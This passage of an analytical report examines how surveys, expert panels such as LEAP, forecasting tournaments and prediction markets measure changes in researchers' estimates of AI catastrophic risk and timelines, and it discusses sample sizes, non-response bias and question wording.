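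The formula assumes that the harm requires HLMI. Dropping that assumption adds a second term, the chance that HLMI does not arrive but weaker AI causes the catastrophe anyway. If researchers in both waves put that risk at 1% in a world without HLMI, the risk given HLMI falls from 6.3% to 5.7%, which is much the same result. The second term would matter more to someone who thinks weaker systems are very dangerous, and many researchers do worry about them. In 2023, 73% said that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern.

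The survey questions fit the formula poorly. The any-cause question has no deadline, so a researcher who always expected HLMI to arrive eventually could move her forecast 13 years earlier and still answer 5%, without changing her view of how dangerous it is. The 100-year question has a deadline, but only one published wave includes it.

The mean answer to the "extremely bad" question, which measures something close to the risk given HLMI, did fall, from 14% to 9%. The offsetting explanation predicts a fall, but this one is too large. To keep the overall risk constant, the probability of HLMI would have had to rise by more than half, which is impossible if researchers already thought HLMI more than 64% likely.

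The 2023 averages don't fit together either. The mean answer was 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment from any cause, but only 9% for an extremely bad outcome assuming HLMI. If catastrophe requires HLMI, assuming that HLMI arrives can't make catastrophe less likely, so the second number should be at least as large as the first. Perhaps respondents had weaker systems in mind, or didn't consider every kind of disempowerment extremely bad. People may also give a higher number when asked only about catastrophe than when it is one of five outcomes that must add up to 100%. Researchers could settle this by asking the same respondents for all three quantities in the formula, with the same deadline and description of the harm.

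AI Impacts has not measured researchers' tolerance for risk. Its closest question, added in 2023, asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower speed, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted since 2023, but the two questions are too different to show it.

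A better series is the share of respondents who thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority, which rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Most of that rise came in years when the median risk estimate did not change. Researchers might have become less tolerant of the same risk or come to think that safety research was more useful, and the question can't distinguish between these explanations.

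### All tasks, all occupations

The 2047 date is for HLMI, which concerns every *task*. AI Impacts asks another random group about full automation of labour, the point when machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023 that group's answer was 2116, 69 years after the HLMI date.

The gap is odd, because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason but point to differences in how the questions are set up. Respondents in the occupations group first estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expect to be among the last to be automated. Only the tasks group is told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Thinking about a specific job, such as surgeon, may make full automation seem further off.

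Answers to the HLMI question also differed by question format. In 2023, respondents given fixed probabilities put the 50% point 17 years away, while those given fixed years put it 34 years away.

Both gaps are bigger than the 13-year shift between waves, so the surveys are a poor guide to when HLMI will arrive. They can still be a good guide to whether opinion has changed, because AI Impacts used the same mix of wordings in both years. If a wording adds ten years to everyone's answer in both 2022 and 2023, the difference between the two years stays the same. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, the expected wait for a 50% chance of HLMI shortened by about 12.5 years, with a confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4, so the change is very unlikely to be due to chance.

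The shift looks less like a steady trend when the 2016 wave is included. The forecast date for full automation of labour went from the late 2130s in the 2016 survey to 2164 in 2022 and 2116 in 2023. The year by which researchers saw a 10% chance of HLMI went from 2025 to 2029 and then to 2027. Of the 32 tasks in both later waves, researchers brought 21 forward between 2022 and 2023, and the average change was one year. But for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, researchers gave later dates in 2023 than in 2016.

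The headline dates also depend on how analysts combine the answers. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve through the three points each person supplies, averages everybody's curves and reports the year when the average reaches 50%. Suppose three people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 90%, 45% and 15%. The average is 50%, so the method gives 2047. But the middle person puts the chance at only 45%, so an analyst who used the year when the median researcher expects even odds would report a later date.

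In December 2024, AI Impacts (2024) published a report by Tom Adamczewski, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* The post announcing it, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, credits him with several improvements on the original analysis and with open code that lets anyone try other methods. To measure a shift, an analyst would have to apply the same method to every wave, because even small changes can alter the results. AI Impacts first reported the 2022 median for HLMI as 2059, then as 2060 after revising its code and data cleaning.

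### Why a median can stay at 5%

People tend to answer questions about probability with round numbers, such as 1%, 5%, 10% or 20%. When many of them choose the same number, the median can stay there even if some answers change.

On the "extremely bad" question in 2023, about 42% of respondents gave less than 5%, 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave 10% or more. The median was in the middle group, where the usual answer was 5%, and would not have reached 10% until half of respondents answered 10% or more. Another 11% of all respondents could therefore have doubled their answers from 5% to 10% without changing the median.

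Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave catastrophe a probability of 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years, so it did not show one of the largest changes in the series.

The median can also make a small difference look large. In 2023 the median answer was 10% on the loss-of-control question and 5% on the any-cause question, but the shares of respondents who answered 10% or more were close, at 51% and 47%. The medians differed so much because those shares fell on either side of 50%.

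A few very high answers can dominate the mean. One answer of 70% adds as much to the total as fourteen answers of 5%. The share of respondents above a fixed level is more useful than the mean or the median for detecting shifts. Respondents still round their answers, but they don't all switch from 5% to 10% at once, so the share changes gradually as opinion does. Reporting the share above several levels, such as 1%, 5%, 10% and 25%, would also show whether the change came from people who were already worried or from those who were not.

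People who answer 5% may also be rounding up from a much smaller number. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, college graduates gave extinction probabilities nearly six orders of magnitude lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that someone with a tiny number in mind would more naturally round to 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave 10% or more, which rounding would not easily explain. The reply is reasonable, though it doesn't prove that people who answer 5% mean it literally. Surveys can still measure change if people use the number in the same way each time.

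### How many respondents a shift requires

Suppose the true share of researchers who give 10% or more rises from 40% to 45%. A survey team wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The standard formula for the number of answers needed in each wave is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The terms in the second bracket measure how much yes-or-no answers vary from person to person. Because the difference is squared, detecting a rise half as large would take about four times as many people.

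The published waves had too few answers to the direct extinction questions to reliably detect a moderate shift. Only 149 people answered the any-cause question in 2022, and 1,321 answered it in 2023. With samples of those sizes, the share giving a probability of 10% or more would have had to change by about 12 percentage points for the surveys to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The average answer rose by half a point, but the margin of error allows anything from a fall of about three points to a rise of about four. Grace and colleagues accurately describe the two years' results as very similar, but that similarity doesn't rule out a moderate shift.

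The "extremely bad" question is better for detecting change because every respondent is asked it. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, a change of about 6.5 points would probably have shown up. The share fell by 10 points, give or take 4.5, so sampling noise is not a plausible explanation.

Randomising a question's wording makes it harder to get a large sample for each version. If AI Impacts gives a question to half of its respondents, it needs about 3,060 people to get 1,530 answers. At a 15% response rate, that means about 20,400 working email addresses, slightly more than it had in 2023. A question that goes to a quarter of respondents would need about 40,800, far more than it collected from the six venues. The team could ask everyone the same extinction question, but it could not check whether the wording affected the answers.

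### The people who don't reply

About 85% of the researchers contacted in 2023 did not take part. If worried researchers are more likely to reply, the results will overstate how worried researchers are, even with a large sample. Sceptical coverage followed, including Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

Self-selection can have large effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers that people attending an event at Harvard about AI risk gave to an adapted version of the any-cause question. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. The paper attributes the difference from AI Impacts' 5% partly to the kind of person who attends such an event, and partly to changes in the wording, the answer format and the date.

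AI Impacts argues that nothing similar happened in its survey. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end, so few can have left in protest at the questions about extinction. Even if the missing people were all among the least worried, the median would still be 5%. The most persuasive evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These respondents are unlikely to have replied out of concern about extinction.

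Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also looked up public information on 369 people who replied and 589 who did not. Researchers in industry, women and highly cited authors were underrepresented, as were people in Asia to a lesser extent. The underrepresentation of people in Asia probably lowers the reported risk, because respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America.

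This is a good reply about the level of concern, because only an extreme pattern of non-response could produce a median of 5% if the true median were negligible. But measuring change requires the bias to stay the same from wave to wave, not just to be small, and most of AI Impacts' evidence comes from 2023 alone.

Some of that evidence also applies to changes between surveys. The move from two venues to six could have created a false shift, so Grace and colleagues compared 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had not. The two groups' dates for HLMI differed by about three months. Geography can't account for the 13-year shift either. Respondents with Asian undergraduate degrees expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the rest, so even going from a sample with none of them to one with only them would produce a smaller shift. Researchers almost certainly came to expect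 HLMI sooner.

The fall in the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance is less certain. In 2022, only 73% of respondents finished the survey, and the published results have no answer to this question for 179 of the 738, so the argument that hardly anyone dropped out does not apply here. If 27% of those 179 people would have given 10% or more, the true 2022 figure was 43% and the fall was half as large. For there to have been no fall, only about 7% of them would have given 10% or more, which seems unlikely. The share therefore probably did fall, but perhaps by a good deal less than 10 points.

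A small change in who replies could also produce a shift by itself. For example, if 40% of researchers would give 10% or more in both waves, and everyone has a 15% chance of replying in the first, the first survey should show about 40%. If the worried group's response rate then rises to 18.4% while the others' stays at 15%, the second will show about 45%, even though nobody has changed their mind and the overall response rate has risen by less than 1.5 points. The check on people who had thought little about the subject might not detect this, because it compares medians, and the median could be 5% throughout.

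The mix of people who respond to the survey could plausibly have changed between waves. AI Impacts has varied the payments it offers, and the survey has become much better known since 2016. The invitations link to earlier editions, which may attract different people now than when few had heard of them. The population surveyed also changes, because each wave draws on people who published the year before, and newcomers may have different views from those they replace.

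AI Impacts could reduce the problem by repeating its comparison of respondents and non-respondents in every wave, and by weighting each sample to the same mix of regions, employers and seniority. It could also report results for NeurIPS and ICML authors separately, so that at least one part of the series always has the same source. These steps would not correct for a change in how willing worried researchers are to reply, which is one reason to also use a panel.

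## Forecasting panels and prediction platforms

In a panel, the same people answer each time, so a change in their answers cannot come from a change in who replied. A panel can also detect a shift with fewer people. With a fresh sample each time, a survey team needs about 1,530 answers per wave to detect a rise from 40% to 45% in the share of researchers who give catastrophe at least a 10% chance. In a panel, only the people who cross the 10% mark matter. If 7.5% of panellists cross it upwards and 2.5% cross it downwards, the team needs

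*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 − 0.05²) / 0.05² ≈ 306

The 0.10 is the share of people who cross in either direction. Most of the saving disappears if people answer erratically. If 25% crossed upwards and 20% downwards, for example, the net rise would be the same but the team would need about 1,400 panellists.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call it the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. In the first three waves, 339 experts completed at least one survey: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. LEAP also includes 60 superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting contests, and about 1,400 members of the American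 public.

FRI pays experts $2,000 for a full year and superforecasters $1,000, plus prizes for accuracy. Each survey has five or six questions, and panellists explain their answers in writing. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. AI Impacts' 2023 survey took about 16 minutes.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) plans to continue surveying its panel for at least three years, roughly once a month. It completed nine waves between June 2025 and June 2026, so the interval has been closer to six weeks. Most waves have their own theme, so a panellist may have answered dozens of questions but hardly any of them more than once. Wave 4, for example, was about AI's effect on AI research and is covered in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

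A panel can still be unrepresentative from the start. Murphy and colleagues found that 28% of participating experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement long concerned about AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Only 8% worked at a leading AI laboratory, compared with 18% of those invited. FRI gives underrepresented groups more weight to correct for this, which made no meaningful difference to the main results.

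Experts also drop out of the panel. The number completing the survey fell by 23% from the first wave to the second, then by 4% from the second to the third. Those who stay may become less typical of their profession, because they practise forecasting every few weeks and can compare their answers with everyone else's. If they move their danger lines, they have really changed their minds, but other experts may not have.

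### One question asked twice

In Wave 8 (20 April to 11 May 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeated a question from the first wave for the first time. It asked panellists how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade", electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Panellists divided 100% among the levels, and FRI used their answers to calculate each person's expected level. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the averages for people who answered both times.

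| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The share of experts who thought level 8 was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice moved from level 7 to level 8. Across all the experts in each wave, including those who answered only once, the average probability of level 9 or above rose from 32% to 35%.

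Individual answers changed more than these averages did. Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves, 15% raised their expected level by more than one point and 11% lowered it by more than one. A repeated cross-section could have found the same small rise in the average, but it could not have detected these opposing individual changes. Some of the changes may be noise, since few people remember exactly how they divided 100% nine months earlier.

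The public barely moved up the scale when asked a second time, which suggests that repeating the question does not by itself raise people's answers. The experts and superforecasters were more likely responding to something that had happened in AI.

Panellists now expect a larger impact from AI than they did in 2025, but that impact may be good or bad. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. The repeated question therefore can't show whether panellists consider a given system more dangerous.

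### Risk under slow and rapid progress

FRI asked about danger directly in Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Panellists estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe, defined as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

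The conditional figures below are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The unconditional figures for 2030 and 2050 are from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | No scenario given | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | – | 10% |

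With rapid AI progress, the median expert's risk estimate is five times as high for 2050 and 2100, and about twelve times as high for 2030. Optimists and pessimists both attributed this partly to governments and society having less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

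These answers measure perceived risk, *r*(*c*, *s*), more closely than any other survey results because the scenario gives a value for *c*. They also allow a rough estimate of a danger line. Someone who shares the median expert's views and will accept at most a 0.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 must place the line between the capable assistant and the machine that outperforms the best humans.

The match with the formula isn't exact. FRI did not specify the safeguards, so each panellist had to imagine them. The rapid scenario also combines very capable AI with its early arrival, and some panellists were worried about the early arrival. The later dates are harder to interpret because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. A panellist who imagines slow progress until then may still expect extremely capable systems by 2060, and her estimate for 2100 will include the risk from them. The 2030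 row therefore most closely reflects the risk panellists see at a particular level of capability.

FRI also asked about catastrophes of the same size from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert put the probability by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two thirds of the risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Panellists who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming part of every route to catastrophe, so a disaster without it was hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial on their own.

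### Separating fear from timelines

If FRI repeats these questions, it could resolve the ambiguity in AI Impacts' results, in which the overall risk stayed flat while HLMI came closer. Suppose there are only two possible futures, slow and rapid. The overall risk is then

P(harm) = P(slow) × P(harm given slow) + P(rapid) × P(harm given rapid)

For 2050, a 25% chance of rapid progress would give 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%, which matches the figure given without assuming a scenario. The 25% is illustrative, since progress could also be moderate and a group's medians need not combine the way one person's probabilities do.

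Now suppose that a later wave puts the overall risk at 3%. At least two different changes of mind could produce that figure.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 25% | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| Panellists expect faster progress | 50% | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Panellists fear the same AI more | 25% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 3% |

In the second row, panellists think powerful AI is more likely to arrive early but no more dangerous once it does, so their danger lines don't move. In the third, they see more risk at every level of capability, so their lines fall unless they have also become more tolerant of risk. A survey that asked only about overall risk would record the same rise in both cases. With answers conditional on capability from the same people, researchers could tell which change had occurred in each panellist's views.

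The wording of the scenarios would have to stay the same, but the question would still slowly change. In 2026, "rapid progress by 2030" described a future four years away, but in 2029 many panellists may know that it is almost certain or nearly impossible. Before then, FRI could add a second pair of scenarios for 2035 and ask about both pairs for a few waves.

Panellists also forecast smaller harms, and these forecasts are useful because they can be checked sooner. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The public's median was 35%. If such an event occurs, experts and superforecasters saw a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. They most often expected it to begin with a cyberattack or an error that AI introduced into critical infrastructure.

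Some harms are already measurable, such as the nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025. The median expert expected reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress. Rapid progress thus raises expected cybercrime losses by about half but multiplies the probability of a catastrophe. An expert could therefore place the danger line very differently depending on which harm she has in mind.

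### When a government will block a release

Another Wave 9 question concerned officials' danger lines. FRI asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034.

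Panellists who expected an early restriction noted that Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, had voluntarily held back a model called Mythos, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also noted that the European Commission would gain new powers under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act in August 2026. Those who expected a later date argued that governments have less reason to act if companies restrain themselves, and that officials usually regulate how people use a product after its release.

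A change in this forecast would be hard to interpret. The date could move earlier because panellists expect stronger systems sooner, because they think officials have become more cautious, or because a new law makes intervention easier. Only greater caution would mean that panellists think officials' danger lines have fallen. The rules for settling the question also exclude some government interventions. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because the company had already released them.

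### What would other panellists say?

To separate experts' fear of AI from their timelines, researchers need a clear probability for each scenario of AI progress. In LEAP's first wave, FRI described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked panellists what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality. FRI reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, although it had not asked panellists directly for those probabilities.

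Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then showed why the two questions have different answers. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of panellists to recognise it if it happens, and 20% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. Her best prediction of the share choosing "rapid" is

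0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

Working backwards from the reported average is just as uncertain. An answer of 23% could come from someone who trusted the panel completely and thought rapid progress had a 23% chance, or from someone with the expectations above who thought the chance was about 4%.

The best answer also depends on the scoring. FRI scores this question by squared error, which rewards predicting the average outcome, 36% in the example. Under absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%, the most likely result. Few people would work this out after reading more than three pages of scenarios, and one superforecaster said publicly that he had misread the question. Many others may have given the probability of rapid progress, in which case the original report was right about them by accident.

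FRI corrected the wording of its report but defended the question. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been, so FRI needs an outcome it can score, and the panel's vote provides one. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers behind LEAP, added that a panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still make a useful prediction about the other panellists. He also said that the error had no large effect on the report's five main findings, which each rest on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted this last point but thought that one question could not separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel. The proposed remedy was to ask for the probability directly and then add questions that FRI could score.

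That would be the better design for measuring a shift. If FRI repeats the original question, some panellists who misread it in 2025 will have since learned what it means. Their answers could change even if their expectations about AI have not.

Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario includes a good deal of progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less than that still had to choose "slow" as the closest match. If panellists pictured the same scenario in Wave 9, the 0.08% risk by 2030 applies to a world where AI has kept improving, so the figure can't be used to estimate the risk if progress had stopped.

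Another criticism of FRI's short summaries came from Good Judgment, a company that supplied LEAP's superforecasters. It complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that a blog post about Wave 5 had lost the nuance of the full report. The company has a commercial interest in how people see its forecasters, but the advice to compare waves using the full reports is sensible.

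### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Before LEAP, FRI's researchers ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether argument could change people's estimates of catastrophic risk. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the two groups of participants as superforecasters, who had proved accurate over short periods, and experts in subjects relevant to humanity's survival. The 169 participants forecast 172 outcomes involving AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. They had to explain their reasoning and had incentives to persuade one another.

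The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, above all about AI. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, using the same threshold of 10% of humanity killed, while the median superforecaster put it at about 2%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion.

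Because the same people took part throughout, this is good evidence that their beliefs were stable. It suggests that existing arguments do little to change informed people's estimates, so a large shift over a few months probably has another cause, such as a striking new model. But the tournament didn't separate beliefs about how soon very capable AI would arrive from beliefs about how dangerous it would be. A superforecaster could have answered 2% because she expected slow progress or because she thought very capable AI would be fairly safe, and better arguments about one question would not have changed her mind about the other.

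The tournament recruited specialists in threats to humanity, while LEAP recruited economists, policy researchers and people who build AI. Because of this difference, comparing the tournament's 12% with LEAP's figures does not show that experts have become less worried.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analysed the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by September 2025. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI. On three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of a gold-medal result at the Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts' errors were larger. Across all subjects, the two groups were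 about equally accurate.

FRI then checked whether the most accurate forecasters shared a view of long-term risk and found that they did not. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of existential risk were all close to zero. The test used only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, so it could easily have missed a modest relationship, but it gives no reason to trust either the worried or the unworried forecasters more. More of the questions will resolve in 2030.

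### Metaculus and prediction markets

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and earn points for accuracy, updates its combined forecasts continuously. Its Ragnarök series on global catastrophes dates from the late 2010s, before LEAP and the tournament. One question is whether the world's population will fall by at least 10% within five years at some point before 2100. Another is whether AI will be the cause if that happens.

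Answers to the second question can change even when fear of AI does not, because the question is conditional on a disaster, whereas LEAP's is conditional on a level of capability. Suppose forecasters put the risk from AI at 2% and the risk from everything else at 8%, so AI's share is 20%. If a treaty on nuclear weapons then cuts the other risks to 3%, AI's share rises to 40%, even though the risk from AI is still 2%. To track the perceived risk from AI, a researcher would have to multiply the share by the overall probability of catastrophe on the same date.

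The people behind a platform's forecast also change. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the Metaculus Cup, a regular contest on current affairs, had 539 human participants in autumn 2025 and 1,130 in spring 2026. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI programs held five of the top ten places by August 2026. These figures show how quickly an open platform's crowd can change, though the Cup's participants aren't necessarily the people who forecast AI catastrophe. Metaculus could treat part of its crowd as a panel by comparing the same users' forecasts over time, but the panel would include only people who choose to come back and update.

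In September 2026 FRI launched a dashboard on which a group of AI models forecasts catastrophic risks. Its risk estimates may become useful, but a change in them would not show that experts had changed their minds, since it could come from new evidence or from replacing one model with another. It is also unclear how well AI models handle conditional forecasts, which *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists among their remaining challenges.

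Forecasts with a fixed deadline drift even when opinions stay the same. If someone thinks the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.2% a year, she should put the chance of one before the end of 2030 at 1.0% in January 2026 and at 0.6% in January 2028, because fewer years remain. A researcher might mistake this drop for growing confidence that AI is safe. The drift is proportionally much slower for questions about 2100. A platform could avoid it by always asking about the next ten years, but the question would then change slightly each time, so tests for unwarranted revisions would no longer apply.

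Forecasters also respond to a question's resolution criteria, the rules a platform will use to settle it. Alexander complains that platforms game these criteria. Even with fair criteria, a forecast can fail to reflect the forecaster's broader belief. Someone certain in May 2026 that Washington would soon act against an AI model could still have given LEAP a low probability if she thought officials would act only after release.

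Extinction presents a more basic problem, because nobody would be left to collect. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is worth nothing to its owner, even if she thinks extinction is likely. The opposite contract pays out in every future in which anyone can spend the money. Traders therefore have no financial reason to push the price of the extinction contract up to the probability they believe is right.

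Scoring forecasts with points doesn't solve this. Suppose a forecaster believes the risk is 10%, and the platform penalises her by the squared difference between her forecast and the outcome, with survival counted as 0 and extinction as 1. If humanity survives, her penalty is 0.01 for reporting 10% and zero for reporting 0%. Reporting 0% would incur a penalty only if humanity went extinct, and then there would be no leaderboard to record it.

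Long waits for payment distort market prices in the other direction. A contract that pays $1 if humanity survives until 2100 is worth only about 5 cents today to a trader who is certain of survival but could earn 4% a year elsewhere. Few people will tie up their money for 74 years to correct a price that overstates the risk. A market's extinction price can therefore be too low or too high, and it may change with interest rates.

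FRI and Metaculus ask about the death of 10% of humanity. This reduces the problem of paying forecasters after a catastrophe, since most people would survive, but it doesn't shorten the wait for an outcome.

### Does accuracy about capabilities carry over to danger?

Forecasts of catastrophe can't be checked in time, so people may be inclined to trust forecasters who have been right about AI's progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd, a writer on AI who joined LEAP in August 2025, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and their six-month predictions tended to come true in six to 18 months.

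Some of the misses were large. In LEAP's first wave, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics test, by 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026. Todd had predicted 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most panellists' predictions. In LEAP's second wave, the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for a comparable achievement was about 2054.

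These errors affect overall forecasts of catastrophe. An expert who expected slow progress and now expects rapid progress should raise her estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2030 or 2050, as in the second row of the earlier example. But she has no reason yet to move her danger line, because she was wrong about when a capability would arrive and may have been right about how dangerous it would be.

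Todd's results suggest that forecasters can be right about AI's effects while being wrong about its capabilities. Most had expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right, even though AI had become much more capable than they predicted. Harm is also an effect on the world, so forecasters need to understand more than test scores to predict it.

A survey of 421 forecasters about 2025 offers a more direct comparison. The group was unusually worried about AI, with three quarters giving at least a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction. Epoch AI found that their median forecasts were nearly exact for FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and for a test of machine-learning research (1.1, against 1.13). Their forecasts about danger were less accurate. The median forecaster gave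 only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give novices meaningful help in making such weapons.

One unlikely event does not make 30% a bad forecast, and a company's rating is a judgement too. The same forecasters also correctly thought OpenAI would probably raise its ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting on their own. Still, the case shows that forecasters can predict test scores well and worry a great deal about extinction, yet underestimate a particular danger.

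Accurate capability forecasts are therefore a reason to trust someone's timeline, but only a weak reason to trust where she places the danger line. Even for timelines, a good record across many questions is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI progressed quickly on many tests at once. Anyone who expected fast progress would have done well on most of the questions, whether through insight or luck.

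Forecasts of harm need to be recorded separately, and Wave 9 has started that record. For 2026, the median expert expected Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid. The FBI's total for the year will be an early test of these forecasts, although it will also depend on much besides AI, including how many victims report their losses.

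## Comparing risk estimates that ask different questions

People who work on AI often compare their p(doom), the probability they give to a disaster caused by AI. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* collects many of these figures and warns that they use different definitions of doom, different deadlines and different assumptions, which is also a problem with surveys.

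In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, surveyed attendees. Of those, 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. A few months earlier, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) had surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see each other's anonymous answers between rounds. Rethink Priorities (2024), a research organisation, reports a figure for the American public. The table also includes results from AI Impacts and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

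| Survey | Who answered | Harm | Deadline | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit, February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | 2100 | None | Median 25% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | AI risk experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to society, from AI with dangerous capabilities | 2030 | No new precautions specific to AI | Mean 21.5% |
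| Rethink Priorities | US public | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None | Median about 15% |
| LEAP, May–June 2026 | AI experts | Death of over a tenth of humanity within five years, caused by AI | 2100 | Rapid AI progress by 2030 | Median 10% |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, caused by AI | None | None | Median 5% |

The Summit's question didn't mention AI, so the AI safety leaders' 25% also covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics. The question also had a deadline, which the one put to AI researchers lacked. The fivefold gap between the two groups' estimates therefore doesn't measure how much more worried the leaders are about AI.

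### Outcome

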